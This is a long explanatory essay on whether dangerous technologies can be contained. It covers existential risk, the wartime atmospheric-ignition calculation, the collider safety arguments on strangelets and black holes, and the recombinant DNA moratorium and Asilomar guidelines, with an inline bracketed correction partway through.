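# Can dangerous technologies be contained while keeping their benefits? Expert reassurance about existential risk and its limits

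## What it means to contain a technology, and to reassure people about it

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, into lighter ones. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin at the end of 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a power station, engineers hold this chain reaction at a steady rate and turn its heat into electricity. A bomb is designed to let the reaction grow unchecked, and it ends in about a millionth of a second. Both uses rely on the same physics and some of the same equipment. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can keep enriching it until it is fit for a weapon. Two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and by the late 1950s reactors were supplying electricity to public grids.

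Nuclear fission raised the question of whether a society can keep the electricity and be safe from the bomb. People have since asked the same question about particle colliders, altered viruses and artificial intelligence. Experts have often answered with reassurance, a public claim that the feared catastrophe cannot happen or can be managed. For fission, the answer so far is mixed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, counts the safety of civilian reactors among the successes of the past forty years, but lists the diversion of nuclear materials to weapons among the most serious remaining risks.

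### Existential risk and dual use

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. This standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). He classifies risks by scope, from a single person to all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing". Existential risks are at the far end of both scales. Even the two world wars and the 1918 influenza fall short of this definition. They killed tens of millions of people, but Bostrom points out that they scarcely show on a graph of world population over the century.

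Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and a world that stays permanently below what it could have reached, for instance because a stable global regime blocks further technological change. Under this definition, containing technology too thoroughly and permanently would therefore cause an existential catastrophe.

Philosophers still disagree about how to define an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves discusses whether to define it by the loss of potential or by the loss of expected value, which is the average value of possible futures, weighted by their probability. The choice makes little difference for a plague that kills everyone. It might matter a good deal for a permanent halt to research, which would certainly reduce humanity's potential but could also remove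 dangers.

Knowledge and tools are dual use when they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The term usually refers to technologies with both civilian and military uses, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biosecurity and Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences*. Fission is the clearest example. The term is broader in the life sciences, where the National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues* (2011) applies it to the beneficial or malevolent use of organisms, reagents, technologies or information. Both senses assume that someone intends harm, but some of the feared catastrophes could happen without such intent. Physicists have no hostile use for colliders, which smash particles or atomic nuclei together, but people worried that running one could cause an accident.

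### What containment covers

The word "containment" has older meanings that can mislead. As Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* notes, it once referred to the American policy of limiting the Soviet Union, and most people now associate it with nuclear power, where it suggests a thick concrete shell. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Bhaskar (2023) use the word more broadly in *The Coming Wave*, defining it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". They expect this ability to come from technical, social and legal mechanisms working together.

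Containment in this sense is an ability, so the absence of disaster does not establish it. A technology may have done no harm because nobody has yet tried to do harm with it. A technology can also be in use everywhere and still be contained. Suleyman told Axios that aircraft are an example, because a very strict licensing regime has made them safe. His definition includes the ability to close a technology down if need be, so a regulator who can fine a product's makers but cannot take it off the market has only part of what he asks for.

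At least four different measures are called containment. The most literal is physical enclosure, as when a laboratory keeps a virus behind sealed doors. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, thinks this kind of "magic box" might be necessary for rogue malware or pathogens, but that containment of most technologies is closer to a set of guardrails. Restricted access leaves the technology in use but limits who may have it. The American export controls on technology for China work this way, and Suleyman has suggested applying similar thinking at home to limit who develops the most powerful AI. Legal limits, such as aircraft licensing, govern how people may build and use an otherwise lawful technology. An outright ban prohibits a technology or one use of it. Governments banned CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and Suleyman would ban AI from election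 campaigns.

The main reason to distinguish these measures is that they fail in different ways. Enclosure fails when something leaks. Restricted access fails when a technology becomes cheap or easy to copy; Suleyman contrasts fighter jets, which have stayed expensive, with transistors, which became cheap. Legal limits bind only those who obey the law, and Suleyman concedes that regulation does not stop accidents or determined bad actors. Bans are hardest to maintain when a technology has large benefits and no substitute. Banning CFCs was easier because cheaper and safer substitutes existed.

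In practice governments combine these measures. Steel and concrete enclose a reactor core, inspectors track enriched uranium, a regulator licenses the power station, and most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scientists may also move from one measure to another. Biologists suspended some early experiments with recombinant DNA, which splices together genetic material from different organisms, and later resumed the work under tighter laboratory rules. The claim that a technology "can be contained" is therefore incomplete until the speaker specifies which of these measures would be used, and against whom.

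### Two kinds of reassurance

Suleyman describes a university seminar, held shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, at which a professor argued that machines for making DNA had become so cheap that one person probably had "the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience immediately objected that the diseases must be difficult to create and that somebody could surely lock down the databases and secure the hardware. Suleyman and Bhaskar treat the whole reaction as a refusal to face bad news. That may be unfair, since some of the objections could have been right and the book gives only Suleyman's side of the exchange. The objection that a deadly virus is difficult to make is mostly a claim about biology, while the objection that somebody could lock down the databases is a claim about what companies and governments are able and willing to do.

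Throughout the subject, reassurances divide in the same way between "it cannot happen", which is a claim about nature, and "it can be handled", which is a claim about institutions. An expert may well hold both, and listeners may not notice the shift between them, but evidence for the first does very little to support the second.

A claim about nature depends on a theory, and its support is a physical argument, a calculation, or some sign that the same process has long occurred in nature without disaster. If the claim is true, it holds in every laboratory and under every government, and nobody has to do anything to keep it true. But if the theory contains an error, there is no second barrier to prevent a catastrophe. A clean record afterwards is also limited evidence that the claim was sound. Recombinant DNA research and the colliders went ahead without catastrophe, and *Social Control of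 Technological Risks* notes that one can read this as responsible assessment, or as "taking a perilous step and simply being lucky".

A claim about institutions depends on different facts, such as who has the authority to stop the work, how many safeguards have to fail before people die, and whether the staff report it when one fails. An organization's past record counts for more here, because organizations usually have small failures before large ones and can learn from them. Airlines and reactor operators, for example, log many faults that hurt nobody. The United States has had one large failure of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the projected number of deaths from its radiation is zero. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 killed about thirty-five people soon afterward and is projected to cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. These figures give some idea of what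 happens when the handling goes wrong, but this kind of evidence is limited because it comes from particular people and machines. Chernobyl had a dangerous design, untrained operators and reckless operation, and a good record in one country did not guarantee safety in another.

Knowledge of a technology's risks and control over them can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Nobody can calculate every way a reactor might fail, but engineers can add layers of protection that work however it fails. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as weak conditions of knowledge offset by strong conditions of control. The article also finds strong control in the collider case, because research depends on public money and authorities can suspend it. However, this control seems to end when the experiment starts.

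[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That control, however, ends when the experiment starts."]

Authorities can refuse to let a collider run, but nobody could manage the feared event once it began. Any reassurance about colliders must therefore be that the event cannot happen.

### Bounds, estimates and expected deaths

Suppose a machine has run 3,000 times without an accident. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000 per run, the machine would have a record this clean only about 5% of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. This is a risk bound, an upper limit on a probability, based on evidence. The true probability may be far lower, even zero.

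Suppose a second machine has run 3,000 times and had three accidents. Its figure of 1 in 1,000 is a risk estimate, a best guess at the actual chance of an accident, so it means something different from the first machine's identical figure. With ten times as many accident-free runs, the first machine's figure would fall to 1 in 10,000 even though the machine had not changed, whereas more runs of the second machine would probably leave its figure about the same.

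Critics sometimes mistakenly quote a bound as if scientists had forecast a disaster at that rate. It is equally wrong to treat the bound as zero because nobody has shown that the danger is real. Bostrom gives the example that even an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there. Decisions should depend on the probability that a reasonable person would assign given the available evidence, and considerable worry can be reasonable when the bound is weak.

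Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive gives 8,000 expected deaths. If one in a million is an upper bound on the probability, 8,000 is an upper bound on expected deaths. This measure also leaves out everyone who would never be born. Bostrom thinks they should be counted, and he estimates that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. With that figure, the same one-in-a-million chance gives an expected loss of at least 10 billion lives.

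### Collingridge's dilemma

Claims about institutions usually assume that people can correct a technology once they see what is wrong with it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, questioned that assumption in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, when too little is known about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

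A technology's harms stay hidden at first because many of them arise only when firms build it at scale and people arrange their lives around it. Change is hard later because those firms and people then have an interest in keeping things as they are. Collingridge thought experts added to the difficulty, since those who work for the organizations behind a technology tend to be too optimistic about it. He recommended favoring technologies that are cheap to correct: many small units rather than a few enormous ones, short lead times, low fixed costs, and several options kept open at once.

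The dilemma does not hold in every case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that a new technology often does its damage through familiar substances, whose effects scientists can predict in advance. Even regulators who start late may catch up, as they did with polluting cars. But the article adds that they can catch up only if nature does not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly in the meantime. An existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition, and it would leave nobody able to impose the controls it had shown to be necessary. Any attempt to prevent one therefore has to rely on early, poor evidence.

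There are three competing views about what to do in that position. The first is that the feared catastrophe cannot happen. The second is that people can manage the danger and keep the benefits. *The Coming Wave* hopes for this but doubts that it is possible. The third is that some dangers cannot be contained without great sacrifice. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, for example, holds that some level of technology will devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. People who hold these views disagree on five questions: whether to believe a very small calculated probability, whether reassuring experts have been right, how much risk the benefits justify, whether anyone can separate a technology's danger from its use, and whether containment lasts.

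## The view that the feared catastrophe cannot happen

Physicists have made the most thorough arguments that a feared catastrophe cannot happen. Their arguments concerned the atomic bomb, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. In each case, someone had proposed a specific way the world might end, and physicists worked out whether it was physically possible.

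### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The worry about the bomb goes back to 1942. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) traces it to the physicist Edward Teller, who suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make hydrogen atoms in air and water fuse into helium. The energy released could fuse more nuclei, until the reaction had consumed the whole atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, studied the question during the war. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in report LA-602, dated August 1946, about a year after the first test.

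Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air, because oxygen nuclei are more stable and would yield little energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments heat nearby nuclei, which helps the reaction continue. But hot nuclei also heat nearby electrons, which then emit radiation. This radiation escapes because air is highly transparent to it, so the reaction loses that energy.

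Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their worst case, nuclei react whenever they touch, and each reaction releases a deliberately high 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

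That margin would be thin if a bomb could heat enough air to such a temperature. They estimated that the heated ball of air would need a radius of more than 50 meters, because the fragments would fly straight out of a smaller one. To heat that much air, a fission bomb would have to burn about 1.5 million kilograms of fuel at perfect efficiency, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned about one kilogram. They conceded that a hydrogen bomb, which did not yet exist, might be more dangerous because less of its energy goes into radiation. But in a ball of air that large, the escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off still more energy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* calls the necessary conditions "simply unattainable by a nuclear bomb".

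The abstract of LA-602 calls a chain reaction in air impossible, but in the conclusion the three physicists wrote only that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread. They left open a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they gave no probability of catastrophe, or any result from which to derive one.

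Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown it was "incredibly impossible" to set the atmosphere on fire, according to a transcript quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314. He later told Kent, through an intermediary, that the analysis was definitive. He thought it made no sense to assign a probability to ignition because nothing could plausibly create the conditions for it, and he dismissed the three-in-a-million figure that Arthur Compton, another leader of the bomb project, had reportedly given.

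Bethe was probably right about the physics. The factor of 1.6 is small because it assumes inflated fusion rates and a temperature that no bomb then planned could produce in enough air. But his confidence rested entirely on calculation. The Los Alamos physicists had no natural example of air reaching such temperatures without burning.

### Cosmic rays and the stability of empty space

The collider physicists had evidence from cosmic rays, which are protons and heavier nuclei that travel through space and hit stars, planets and one another. Some have far more energy than any accelerator can supply. If a kind of collision has already happened an enormous number of times without disaster, a few more should be safe.

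Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied this reasoning in 1983 to a danger called vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, a violent enough collision might create a small bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its way. Hut and Rees counted the collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. Any bubble that had formed there would already have reached us.

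Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, updated this count to about 10^47 past collisions between iron nuclei at energies comparable to RHIC's. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a bound of 2 × 10^-36 on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. RHIC collides gold nuclei, which are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and for nuclei that heavy the bound is about 2 × 10^-26. This figure involves some extrapolation, because nobody had measured the heaviest cosmic rays at such high energies, but even a bound a billion times higher would be tiny. The observer selection effect is a more awkward problem, since nobody could count collisions in a region where the vacuum had decayed.

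### Killer strangelets at Brookhaven

Public alarm about RHIC began with black holes and strangelets rather than vacuum decay. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared to start the machine, *Scientific American* printed a letter about the danger of black holes, with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Wilczek dismissed the black hole danger but added that RHIC might produce "strangelets", a speculative new form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about the machine's safety still spread through the media. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the disaster scenarios, and their work became the review by Jaffe and colleagues.

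Protons and neutrons consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so packing many together forces some into high-energy states. A third kind of quark makes more low-energy states available. The energy saved might outweigh the strange quarks' extra mass. If so, a lump of strange matter would be more stable than an ordinary nucleus, and ordinary matter could release energy by turning into it.

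Kent lists five conditions for a "killer strangelet" disaster:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets can be stable with a negative electric charge.
3. RHIC's collisions can produce negative strangelets that last long enough to be dangerous.
4. A strangelet can survive the further collisions that slow it down in the surrounding matter.
5. It then fuses with nuclei to make larger negative strangelets, in a runaway reaction that consumes the Earth.

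The charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an unusual heavy atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, becoming positive for a while. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract the next nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth once it started. The theoretical case for safety therefore depends on the first three conditions.

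They thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that strange matter is stable. Searches had found none, and in calculations it is stable only if the forces between quarks have values that physicists do not favor. A negatively charged strangelet is even less likely. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds, so a strangelet should contain somewhat fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. Stronger forces between the quarks could make the charge negative, but they would also tend to break the strangelet apart.

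The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. A strangelet is cold and loosely bound, while a collision of gold nuclei is extremely hot, so physicists have compared making one to making an ice cube in a furnace. Experiments at the AGS, an older and weaker accelerator at Brookhaven, gave a rough idea of the odds. Each proton or neutron added to a clump multiplies the probability by about 0.02, and each strange quark multiplies it by an estimated 0.2. Collisions readily make clumps of two, so a strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons, with a charge of −1 and 22 strange quarks, would need 18 more particles. The probability of making one is about 0.02^18 × 0.2^22, or 1 in 10^46, per collision, and about 2 × 10^-35 over the ten years of RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues considered this a generous overestimate because it assumes that any such clump would automatically rearrange itself into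 strange matter.

Jaffe and colleagues also found evidence on the Moon that did not depend on theories of quarks. The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays strike its iron-rich soil directly. If a dangerous strangelet had ever come to rest there, it would have converted the whole Moon into strange matter. But strangelets produced by cosmic rays would be moving fast, and most would break up in the soil, so they counted only one lunar collision in a million. At AGS energies, 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei therefore count as 10^22, which puts the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet below about 10^-22 per collision. Multiplying by RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^-11 on the chance that RHIC would produce one.

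The result depends heavily on which lunar collisions one accepts as a fair imitation of RHIC, as the figures of Jaffe and colleagues make clear:

| Lunar collisions | Number in 5 billion years | Bound on disaster over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energy | 10^28 | 2 × 10^-11 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^22 | 10^-5 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, AGS energy | 10^23 | 2 × 10^-6 |
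| Gold-like nuclei on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10^17 | 1 (no protection) |

They put most weight on the first row because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies, and they thought iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold. The Moon's survival gives no reassurance to someone who insists on RHIC's exact conditions.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out that a strangelet could emerge almost at rest from a collision at RHIC, because the two beams meet head-on. But when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products keep moving at nearly the speed of light. If strangelets form only at the center of a collision and share its motion, practically none would survive in lunar soil, however many had formed. The three physicists therefore turned to a rarer event, in which two cosmic rays of similar energy collide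 head-on in space.

Dar and colleagues let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Over ten billion years, head-on encounters would leave about 10^-41 × p strangelets in each cubic centimeter of the galaxy. The gas that forms a star like the Sun originally fills about 10^57 cubic centimeters, so each star would contain about 10^16 × p strangelets. A strangelet would eventually consume its star and release more energy than a supernova. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars and about five supernovae every thousand years. If p were 10^-19, strangelets would cause explosions about half as often as supernovae occur, and astronomers would surely have noticed, so p must be lower. This puts the chance of making a dangerous strangelet during ten years of RHIC below 2 × 10^-8, or 1 in 50 million. If strange matter consumes stars too slowly to resemble a supernova,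 they found that the bound weakens by a factor of 100 at worst.

Their argument does not cover a strangelet that lives longer than a ten-millionth of a second but decays long before the surrounding gas becomes a star. Such a strangelet would disappear harmlessly in space, but at RHIC it would have time to stop and start growing. The Moon argument covers this case, because a strangelet in lunar soil would have just as much time to react as one at RHIC. To escape both bounds, a strangelet would have to form only at the center of a collision and also have a lifetime in this range. Jaffe and colleagues considered such combinations contrived and noted that escaping a bound does not make a strangelet any more likely. Still, after Kent had criticized their earlier confidence in the bounds, they conceded that no purely empirical limit was fully satisfactory and rested their case on theory.

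Dar and colleagues similarly conceded that someone can always invent an assumption that defeats this kind of argument. Their example was a strangelet that stops growing at around the mass of the Earth, in which case every star could contain a strange core without our knowing. They estimated that this would require nature to be tuned to about one part in 10^49, so they did not regard it as a reasonable doubt.

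### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The RHIC review had dealt with black holes quickly. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that even if all the energy of a collision were squeezed into the smallest relevant space, gravity would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10^22. That calculation assumes that gravity behaves the same way at tiny distances as at large ones. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's theoretical grounds for excluding black holes at existing accelerators. In some theories, space has extra dimensions too small to see and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, so the LHC might be able to make microscopic black holes. The arithmetic in 1999 was correct, but one of the premises had become doubtful within a decade. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, needed an argument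 that did not depend on a single theory of gravity.

In CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have struck the Earth since it formed. About 10^17 proton collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its planned lifetime, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programs on the Earth. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, which raises the figure to about a billion programs there. Including the stars of the visible universe brings the total to about 10^31.

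These numbers don't settle the question, because speed matters here as it did for strangelets. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, whereas the LHC could create one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore gave a series of safety arguments, each of which assumes that the one before it has failed.

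They began with the expectation that a microscopic black hole would vanish almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes radiate away their energy. Nobody has observed this radiation, and parts of his original derivation rest on doubtful assumptions, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay, because it permits any decay that no conservation law forbids, and ordinary particles could carry away every conserved quantity in a black hole made from quarks. Such a black hole should decay in about 10^-27 seconds.

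Even if black holes do not decay, most that form from quarks would carry electric charge, as quarks do, and charged objects steadily lose energy as they move through matter. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would therefore stop inside the Earth if they had a mass of up to about 7 trillion electronvolts (TeV), and heavier ones would stop inside the Sun. The Earth and the Sun have both lasted for billions of years. A black hole could avoid stopping if it shed its charge, but the process for doing so follows from much the same quantum principles as Hawking's radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes lose their charge but never decay.

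They then assumed that. A neutral, stable black hole from a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth and even the Sun, so their survival is no longer evidence of safety. The risk then depends on how quickly a trapped black hole would grow. Its growth rate depends on the crossover radius, the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, higher-dimensional form to the ordinary one.

If the crossover radius is below about 200 ångströms, a trapped black hole would need longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to grow significantly, even at the fastest possible rate. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the radius of an atom.) With a larger crossover radius, it might consume the Earth sooner, but the same strong gravity would also have let black holes destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remnants of dead stars. Cosmic rays would have created many black holes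 on these stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones. Giddings and Mangano assumed the slowest possible growth and still found that the stars would have disappeared long ago. Astronomers observe some that are at least a billion years old, which excludes any crossover radius above about 15 ångströms. Together, the two arguments cover every possible radius, overlapping between 15 and 200 ångströms.

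Of all these arguments, this one seems the hardest to reject. A critic must deny Hawking radiation, accept a loss of charge for which no consistent theory exists, and then dispute how matter falls toward a heavy object at distances where physicists have tested the laws well. Giddings and Mangano also chose the assumption less favorable to their argument wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed that the most energetic cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would create fewer black holes, although the evidence increasingly pointed to protons.

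The CERN review adopted these results. Mangano co-wrote both documents, so the review was not an independent check, but it did add new evidence on strangelets. Dar and colleagues had found that their margin of safety was about 50,000 times smaller for heavy nuclei at the LHC than at RHIC, and they had recommended arguments that relied more on the physics of the collisions. By 2008 RHIC had supplied the data for such arguments. Ellis and colleagues reported that particles emerged from its collisions in the proportions expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, which is far too hot for strangelets. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, followed the same pattern and so supported the comparison with the Moon. Strangelets also need a high density of protons and neutrons, and this density falls as the collision energy rises, so the LHC should be less likely to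 make them than RHIC was. Ellis and colleagues added that a thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test of this reasoning.

### Where physical arguments stop

The collider arguments are strong partly because the fears were so specific. A strangelet disaster needs five things to be true, and physicists could examine each one using theories that experiments had already tested. The evidence from cosmic rays also gives some reassurance about dangers that nobody has thought of. If ordinary high-energy collisions could destroy a planet by any mechanism, planets would be disappearing, unless only slow-moving products are dangerous. LA-602 offered no such reassurance, so the "distant probability" it left of another kind of burning was a real gap, though probably a small one. As Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later pointed out, no argument of this type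 rules out an error in the argument itself.

Biology has natural trials too, but they are less useful. Viruses constantly mutate and exchange genes, so an enormous number of variants have already arisen. That is some evidence that a small random change will not produce a plague that kills everyone, but it is much weaker evidence about a designed virus. Natural selection favors whatever spreads, while a biologist can select for other properties or combine genes from organisms that never meet in the wild. The cosmic-ray argument works because natural collisions already exceed the collider's energies, but no one can say that every virus a laboratory might build has a natural equivalent.

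For AI there is even less evidence. The systems that companies have already released are evidence mainly about systems of similar ability, and developers are trying to build more capable ones. Collider physicists also built machines more powerful than any before, but cosmic rays had long since reached higher energies. AI has no such precedent, and the nearest natural comparison, human intelligence, has harmed other species. Nor can anyone settle the question by adding up the energy gains and losses of a single mechanism, because the outcome depends on what a system can do, who uses it and how other people respond. Anyone who wants to reassure the public about AI or an engineered virus therefore has to argue, at least in part, that people can manage the danger.

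## The view that the danger can be managed and the benefits kept

The case for managing a dangerous technology starts from history. New technologies usually do their first damage on a small scale. People notice, companies and regulators respond, and the technology becomes safer as it becomes more powerful. Someone who holds this view has to show that people will see trouble coming and act in time, but not that a catastrophe is physically impossible.

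The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) gives a clear version of this argument in *ASI existential risk*, although he doubts it. He imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The "best skeptical response of all", he writes, is that other safeguards remain even if such a virus is possible and the AI would help. Governments can control the equipment that makes DNA, companies can screen orders for viral sequences, police can look for the plotters, and the defenders will have superintelligence too.

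More generally, supporters of this view argue that people should allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise, as governments did with the ozone hole through the Montreal Protocol. Nielsen accepts much of this. He thinks that for every failure such as asbestos or leaded gasoline, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems institutions largely overcame, and he expects the same approach to work well for AI in the short term. He doubts that it will keep working, because AI may improve faster than institutions can adapt.

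The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar position in a 1955 essay, quoted at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024). He thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that the only safeguard was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He took some hope from humanity having come through similar tests before. But this safeguard is less comforting than it sounds, because it may leave little room for mistakes.

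### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Recombinant DNA is the usual example of successful management. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined three genes from the bacterium *E. coli* to the DNA of SV40, a virus that can cause tumors in rodents. Berg later said he wanted the virus to carry new genes into mammalian cells. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg's colleague Robert Pollack worried that the new molecules might get into *E. coli*, which lives in human intestines as well as in laboratories. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiments. Other groups moved quickly, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* new genes for resistance to an antibiotic.

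In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. They had no power to enforce this, and many scientists objected, but Berg and Singer (1995) report in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium.

About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar on the California coast in February 1975. They had very little data. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the participants, saw that nobody could measure the hazard without doing the experiments that might create it. *Trust in Science* quotes him asking how anyone could find out the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

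The participants decided that most of the work should resume behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Maxine Singer and three colleagues set out the details in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They expected the first estimates to be partly intuitive, so they wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as knowledge improved. They defined four levels:

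| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Biologists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but probably no more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Some probability of an organism that could cause significant disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, low air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened host organisms |
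| High | The organism could do severe harm to workers or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

The participants expected the most from biological barriers, meaning bacteria and viruses too delicate to survive outside the laboratory. They thought such strains could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that researchers test them before relying on them. They judged some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 liters of an organism that could make harmful products.

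### From strict rules to few rules

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 required K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened form of K-12, of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm that the weakened form was safe by feeding it to animals.

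At first the guidelines applied only to researchers funded by the NIH. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, recounts that other federal agencies then adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Congress considered several bills, including proposals for a total moratorium, but passed none of them. Some states and towns made their own rules.

By 1978 the guidelines seemed needlessly strict. The NIH issued a looser version that December, which required officials to publish any further proposed change at least 30 days before the advisory committee debated it in public. The committee also gained fourteen members, six of them from outside biology. In January 1980 the NIH eased the physical requirements for many experiments with K-12, which was the host in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether. That year David Baltimore, who had also helped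 write the Asilomar statement, and Allen Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

In 1995, Berg and Singer concluded that the scientists who had expected no danger were right. Biologists had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and most of the work was no longer regulated. Research had also shown that genes move between species in nature, which largely removed the fear that moving them in a laboratory would disrupt evolution.

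Berg still defended the caution. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by the research group AI Impacts, quotes him as saying in 2007 that he and his colleagues "overestimated the risks" but had no data, so it was sensible to be prudent. In 2015 he said that members of his committee had privately believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk".

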